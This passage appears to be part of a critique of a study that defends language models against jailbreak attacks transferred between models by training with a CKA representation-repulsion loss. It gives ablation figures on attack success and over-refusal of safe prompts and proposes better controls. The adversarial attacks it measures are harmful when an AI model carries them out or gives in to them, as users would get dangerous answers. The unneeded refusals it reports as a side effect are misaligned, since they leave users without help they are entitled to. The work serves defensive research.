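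| 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.0% | 76.4 points |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 0.28 | 0.97 | 1.1% | 4.1 points |
| 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.5% | 49.0 points |

Attacks already failed to transfer without the CKA term, when similarity on harmful prompts was highest, so lowering similarity was not necessary to stop them. The term seems more useful for limiting the side effects of the other losses, since the model refused far fewer safe prompts with the chosen setting. However, a small weight made unnecessary refusals much more common.

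Wertheizer and colleagues report that CKA repulsion alone also suppresses attacks, but that at full strength it worsens answers to harmless prompts. This is weak evidence that dissimilarity protects a model, because a model that can't answer harmless prompts well may also be unable to give a useful harmful answer.

Attacks made directly on the defended models suggest that the defence also increases general resistance. Across five models and five kinds of attack, success fell in 21 of the 25 combinations and rose in none. The source and target are the same model in these tests, so a difference between their representations can't explain the fall.

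Transfer also fell for attacks from sources other than the anchor. According to the automated judge, the success rate on Mistral fell from 47% to 1% for attacks from the anchor, and from 34% to 1% on average for attacks from the 18 other sources. A mechanism specific to the anchor should have reduced the success of its attacks more than that of the others, but a difference would be hard to see with both rates so close to zero.

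A better control would compare versions with and without the CKA term after tuning both to refuse the same share of safe prompts. A weaker defence would leave enough successful attacks to show whether transfer falls further as similarity falls. The researchers could also train a version with the same refusal behaviour but higher CKA with the anchor. If similarity causes transfer, attacks from the anchor should then succeed more often, while the success rate of attacks from unrelated models should change less.
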